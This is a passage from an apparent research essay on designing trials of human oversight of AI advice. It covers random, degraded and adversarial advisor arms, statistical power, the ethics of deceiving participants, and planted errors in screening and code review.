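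Two sets of totals would settle this question without a new experiment. One is how often the assisted students accepted and rejected right and wrong recommendations, the four outcomes that *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts. The other is how often unaided students' decisions matched the same recommendations. None of the three studies recorded a first answer before the advice, so measures based on one, such as those in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), are not available.

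New experiments would still be needed to explain why the students' reviews were faster. The citations may have led students straight to the relevant page, or students may have checked less because a cited recommendation looked reliable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes evidence that users mistake the presence of citations for a sign of accuracy. Matching a quotation to the file proves that it is genuine, but not that it supports the recommendation.

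A degraded assistant could separate these explanations by giving wrong recommendations for a random selection of requirements, each citing a genuine passage that does not support it. Students who read the citations should notice the mismatch, while students who only see that a citation exists would accept the recommendation. A group given citations but no recommendations would also help, since this kind of assistance worked best in the first fact-checking comparison. If those students were as fast and accurate as students given both, the benefit would come from finding the right page, and the court could leave out the recommendations.

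## A trial of human oversight with a full set of control advisors

Most experiments with a control advisor use only one kind, and each kind fails to rule out some explanations. For example, if law students did well with an assistant that cited irrelevant passages, they might have read the citations closely, or they might already have known a lot about debt law. The table compares the controls.

| Control | What stays the same | What changes | Explanation it excludes | Main weakness |
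|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second look without advice | Questions, time, reference material | Whether there is any advice | Overseers already knew the answers | People may try less hard with nothing to check |
| Different label | The advice itself | Its supposed source | The content of the advice caused the effect | Measures deference to a source, not error detection |
| Inert sham | Appearance, belief in having help | Useful content | Belief or extra effort caused the benefit | Hard to build if the system must always give an answer |
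| Random advisor | Questions, style, format | The link between advice and truth | The score only reflects the advisor's accuracy | People may notice and become suspicious |
| Random preferences | The agent's skill | Which defensible option it favours | The agent and the overseer share the same training | No right answers, so no errors to detect |
| Degraded advisor | Most of the advice | The error rate | There were too few errors to catch | People adapt to the error rate |
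| Adversarial advisor | Questions, underlying model | Which side it argues for, and how well | Overseers catch only careless errors | Rejecting everything earns a perfect score |

A single trial can include the second look and the random, degraded and adversarial advisors when people review a model's answers to questions with known correct answers.

### Five arms

Suppose the real model is right on 90% of a set of two-option questions, such as whether a summary of a document is accurate. Experimenters randomly assign each participant to one of five arms:

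- no advice, only a second look at the question;
- the real model, with its own answers, explanations and mistakes;
- a random advisor, for which a coin flip picks the option and the same model writes the explanation;
- a degraded advisor, which is right on a random 70% of questions;
- an adversarial advisor, for which the model always argues for the wrong option as persuasively as it can.

In every arm, participants first read the question and its reference material without answering. They then see a second screen with the advisor's answer or, in the first arm, a request to look again. They answer only after this second screen, so participants in every arm get two looks at the question.

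The random and degraded advisors use the same set of explanations, one for each option of each question, and differ only in how likely they are to present one for a wrong option. If participants reject 50% of wrong answers in one arm and 35% in the other, the cause must be how often they saw errors, because the errors were the same in both arms.

The table shows the final accuracy that four kinds of overseer would reach. Each would get 60% right alone.

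| Overseer | No advice | Real model (90% right) | Degraded (70%) | Random (50%) | Adversarial (0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 60% | 90% | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| Ignores the advice | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detects errors (*h* = 0.944, *r* = 0.5) | 60% | 90% | 81% | 72% | 50% |
| Answers when sure, defers otherwise | 60% | 92% | 76% | 60% | 20% |

The most useful comparison is between the random arm and the arm without advice:

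(1 + *J*)/2 − *q* = ½[*J* − (2*q* − 1)]

The difference in accuracy between these two arms is half the distance between *J* and the own-knowledge floor. It is 12 points for the overseer who detects errors, zero for the two who rely only on what they already know, and −10 for the one who always defers. The two overseers at zero differ in the adversarial arm, where they score 60% and 20%.

The adversarial arm is most useful when compared with the random arm. If participants reject 50% of the random advisor's wrong answers but only 30% of the adversary's, they are worse at catching wrong answers that are argued more persuasively. The comparison is fairest on the first few questions, before participants in the adversarial arm have learned how unreliable their advisor is.

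Averages can also hide differences between participants. If half of them always defer and half detect errors, the random arm averages 61%, almost the same as if everyone had ignored the advice. Individual scores should show two groups, centred on 50% and 72%, because chance moves a person's score by about 8 points either way over 40 questions.

### How many judgments the trial needs

Suppose the real model is even better and gets 95% right. In 1,000 independent judgments, participants see only 50 wrong answers. If they reject about half of these, the standard error of *r* is √(0.25/50), or about 7 percentage points, so the true value could plausibly be from 36% to 64%. With a random advisor, 1,000 judgments include 500 wrong answers, and the standard error is about 2 points.

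Judgments made by the same person are not independent. Someone who goes along with one wrong answer from an advisor will probably go along with the next, so the second judgment adds less information than the first. If each person either always or never defers, testing someone on twenty wrong answers provides no more information about them than testing them on one.

The usual correction multiplies the squared standard error by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of wrong answers each person sees and *ρ* is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. The table assumes that 25 people make 40 judgments each and that *ρ* is 0.1.

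| Advisor | Wrong answers in total | Wrong answers per person | Standard error of *r* if independent | Standard error of *r* after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time | 50 | 2 | 7.1 points | 7.4 points |
| Right 50% of the time | 500 | 20 | 2.2 points | 3.8 points |

The random advisor is still more precise, but now by a factor of two instead of about three. Recruiting more people and asking each fewer questions would restore most of that advantage. Questions cause a similar problem, because one especially misleading answer can fool many participants. The trial therefore also needs a large set of questions and an analysis that accounts for variation among both people and questions.

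A sample of 100 people per arm, each answering 40 questions, would be enough for the main comparison. Assuming the same correlation of 0.1, the difference between the random arm and the arm without advice would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. The trial would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6.5 points, about half the 12 points predicted for overseers who detect errors.

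### Keeping the arms alike

The explanations must be equally long and fluent in every arm, or participants may respond to the writing instead of the reasoning. Length alone can change how many mistakes people find. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI trained models to criticise computer code. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to mention a given bug, but longer critiques also contained more trivial or imaginary problems.

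Contractors in that project had inserted bugs into some of the code, and McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell which code had been changed. Small models performed poorly, which suggests that the changes did not leave obvious traces. An oversight trial could use a similar check, but the classifier should be given only superficial features such as length, formatting and common words. If it can separate wrong explanations from right ones, participants may be able to as well, without understanding the question.

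Experimenters should also ask participants which kind of advisor they think they had, and can summarise the guesses with the blinding index that Shi and colleagues chose for their aneurysm trial. Asking participants what share of the advisor's answers they think were right is more informative. Suspicion alone can change behaviour. Collins points out that in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people who believed they were being deceived were less likely to go along with the group.

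Errors on easy questions may discourage people from using an advisor more than errors on hard ones do. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) preregistered this hypothesis on the grounds that errors on easy questions are more surprising. It cites an experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people thought a model was less accurate when its errors were on tasks described as easy. If errors are assigned to questions completely at random, some participants will see several errors on easy questions and others will see none. To prevent this, experimenters can use a pilot without advice to sort the questions by how accurately people answer them, then randomise errors separately within the easy and hard groups.

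Five arms allow ten pairwise comparisons. With three measures (accuracy, *h* and *r*) and separate results for easy and hard questions, a researcher could easily find a significant difference by chance. Collins compares research on human-AI interaction to psychology in about 2005, with small samples and no preregistration. The trial should therefore specify in advance its main comparison, its rules for excluding participants, how it will count unanswered questions, and which results would count as deference, such as a lower score with the random advisor than without advice.

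### What to tell participants

The simplest way to make people treat a random advisor like the real model is to tell them it is the real model. This is a lie, and researchers disagree about when such lies are acceptable.

Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, explain why an ordinary placebo trial does not involve lying to patients. Doctors tell patients that they will get either a drug or a placebo, so they withhold information but say nothing false. In the balanced placebo design, researchers tell some people that they are getting the drug and others that they are getting the placebo, then give half of each group the opposite, so two of the four resulting groups have been lied to. Researchers also lie to participants when they introduce a random advisor as a leading AI model.

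The American Psychological Association's rules, as Miller and colleagues quote them, allow psychologists to deceive participants only if the study's value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress, and they must explain any deception afterwards and let participants withdraw their data. According to Collins, experimental economists effectively ban false statements, partly because participants who discover a deception may distrust the next experimenter. Many people on online platforms take part in many studies, so deception in one field can affect results in another.

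Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, argues that participants who learn of the deception afterwards can withdraw their data but can no longer decline to take part. In an oversight trial, explaining the deception also serves to correct any false claims about medicine or law that the adversarial advisor persuaded participants to believe.

Miller and colleagues propose "authorized deception" as a compromise. Participants read in the consent form that the researchers have deliberately misdescribed parts of the study and will explain them at the end. This might make participants too wary. In an experiment by Holmes and Bennett, students expected electric shocks that never came, and a general warning that psychologists occasionally use deception made no difference to their anxiety, pulse or breathing. But a form that discloses deception in the study itself could have a stronger effect,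 particularly when the study is about whether to trust someone.

Researchers could instead truthfully tell everyone in the five-arm trial that they will get one of several advisors, some much more reliable than others. However, the four advisors are right 90%, 70%, 50% and 0% of the time, an average of only 52.5%. Participants who know this should treat the first answer they see as only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so those with the real model would check it far more carefully than they would at work.

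Mixing advisors within each person's session reduces this problem. For example, each participant could review 40 answers in random order, 34 from the real model and 6 from the random advisor. The instructions could truthfully say that most answers come from a model that is right nine times in ten, that a few come from a source that is right half the time, and that the answers won't be labeled by source. Overall, the answers would still be right 84% of the time. Participants' responses to the 6 random answers would show how people treat right and wrong answers they have no special reason to suspect. Each person would see only about three wrong answers from the random advisor, so the trial would need 167 people to collect 500. But the standard error of *r*, again with a correlation of 0.1, would be about 2.4 points, lower than with 25 people who each see twenty wrong answers.

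A true description of an advisor can still mislead participants. Collins describes experiments by Logg and colleagues in which the "algorithm" that supposedly estimated a person's attractiveness was just an average of other people's estimates. Calling this an algorithm is defensible, but most participants probably imagined something more sophisticated. Asking a few people in a pilot to describe the advisor in their own words would show how they understood it.

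### Planted errors in routine work

People in a trial know they are in one, so some organisations plant errors in everyday work to find out how people behave there. The best-established example is airport security, where software adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners learn at once whether they caught the fake. Under EU rules, many airports require screeners who catch too few fakes to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

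The fakes are not always convincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners at a European airport rate the realism of 600 of the images. The screeners rated 34% of them unrealistic, either because the object was oddly positioned or because no attacker would have put it there. One example was a gun lying on top of a small purse. They rated 65% of the fakes projected onto loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those projected into bags.

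Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the fakes. If they caught every unrealistic fake, they caught only about 82% of the rest ((0.88 − 0.34)/0.66). Riz à Porta and colleagues likewise conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. The researchers still consider the hit rate suitable for comparing screeners, because those who catch more fakes also do better on a separate certification test.

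In its project on code, OpenAI used planted bugs to compare human and AI reviewers. Contractors added subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also tried to confirm that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, who had a median of five years' experience in Python, then spent about fifty minutes reviewing each program. AI critics caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers. Selecting bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed should have favoured the human reviewers, so it cannot explain the result.

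McAleese and colleagues also tested critics on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. These were more natural, but a contractor had already caught every one, so the set excluded bugs that people tend to miss. The planted bugs were harder to find and more severe on average, but they were not typical of a language model's mistakes. An estimate of *r* from ChatGPT's own bugs would probably be too high. Errors made to order can bias the estimate in either direction, and the planted bugs here probably make it too low.

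In the same project, the critic also found supposed problems in ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had rated flawless. Other contractors who read these answers alongside the critiques agreed in 24% of cases that the critic had found a serious problem. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers rated flawless. The critic may have found real errors, but contractors may also have lowered some ratings because a fluent critique told them something was wrong. A sham critic that objected in the same style to randomly chosen passages would show how often contractors do this.

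### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and evidence from planted cases indicates that it probably affects experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part in a study but did not know which cases were planted. The software identified a case as planted only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it. None reported recognising a planted case.

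Cancer was present in about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read during this period, including the planted ones. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer.

| Setting | Cancers missed | False alarms | *J* | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% | 0.50 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% | 0.61 | 1.8 | −0.3 |

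The last three columns follow from the two error rates. The higher *c* in the clinic means radiologists were less willing to report a cancer there. They may also have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, though the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, so those seven could be seen.

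Besides the difference in how rare cancer was, the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their laboratory readings. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful in the laboratory than in the clinic. A perfect comparison is impossible because radiologists in a clinic would immediately notice if half of their patients had cancer.

Adding reviewers does not necessarily solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. Voting reduces errors only if each voter is right more than half the time.

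### How planted errors change what they measure

If errors are easier to notice when they are common, planting more of them should make people more alert. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 users of a medical labelling app. A fifth of the unlabelled cells were cancerous in every condition. The experimenters mixed in other cells, for which users immediately learned the right answer, and varied how many of those were cancerous. When 20% of them were, users missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous unlabelled cells. When 50% were, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

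Planting errors and giving feedback on them therefore changes how reviewers perform as well as measuring it. An airport that projects fake threats every day measures its screeners under their usual working conditions. But a company that plants bugs for one week measures its reviewers only under that week's conditions, and they will probably catch fewer bugs after it ends.

The extra alertness may also be limited to the kind of error planted. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a rare T or O among similar shapes, with added trials that always contained one of the letters. When every added trial contained a T, students found more of the rare Ts in the other trials but no more of the rare Os (and vice versa). Eye tracking in another experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter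 they had seen more often. If the same is true of reviewing AI output, planting arithmetic mistakes could make people better at finding arithmetic mistakes but no better at finding invented citations, and the detection rate for planted errors would be a poor guide to the rate for other kinds.

Telling people about the planted cases does not prevent these effects. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) told observers that they had added many fake targets, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. The fakes raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, observers probably found more of the real targets, but their false alarms nearly tripled and they became no better at telling targets from background. Becker and colleagues saw no such rise in false alarms, probably because a T is easy to recognise once someone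 looks at it. Many errors in AI answers are more like the blurred spots in Chen and Howe's images, which people could confuse with the background even when looking straight at them.

An advisor that is often wrong may still rarely make one kind of error. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) asked students to find cancers in 300 mammogram images, 30 of which contained one. A computer aid was right two-thirds of the time, and students knew only that it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In two of the four experiments, every image came with a message for or against cancer. The aid was right in only 20 of its 110 messages suggesting cancer (18%), but in 180 of its 190 messages suggesting none (95%). A student who believed every reassuring message would usually be right, but would miss 10 of the 30 cancers. Patterson and Kunar found that students relied too much on the aid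 in all its forms, but missed fewer cancers when it gave a definite warning for some images and no message for the rest. A trial of oversight should calculate *r* separately for false alarms and false reassurance when one is more dangerous than the other.

### From half wrong to rarely wrong

A trial with a random advisor can show whether people can detect a model's errors at all, and which of two interfaces helps them more. It is less reliable for predicting what share of errors they will catch when errors are rare.

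The mammography figures allow a rough estimate of the possible difference. Suppose reviewers in the random arm have an *h* of 0.944 and an *r* of 0.5, and that rare errors make them as reluctant to object as they made the radiologists. If their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stays the same, *r* falls to about 0.33 and *h* rises to about 0.98. With the 90% model, they would catch a third of the errors instead of half, but their final accuracy would rise from 90% to 91% because they would also reject fewer right answers.

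The drop could be smaller with this model, since an error rate of 10% is much higher than a cancer rate of 1%. It could be larger if people become worse at recognising errors as well as more reluctant to report them. Experimenters can test whether recognition gets worse by comparing the random arm with the 6 random answers in the mixed pool, where only 16% of all answers are wrong. If *d*′ is about 1.6 in both, the rarity of errors has only made reviewers less willing to object. If *d*′ is lower in the mixed pool, reviewers have also become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the random arm overstates how well they do this in ordinary work.
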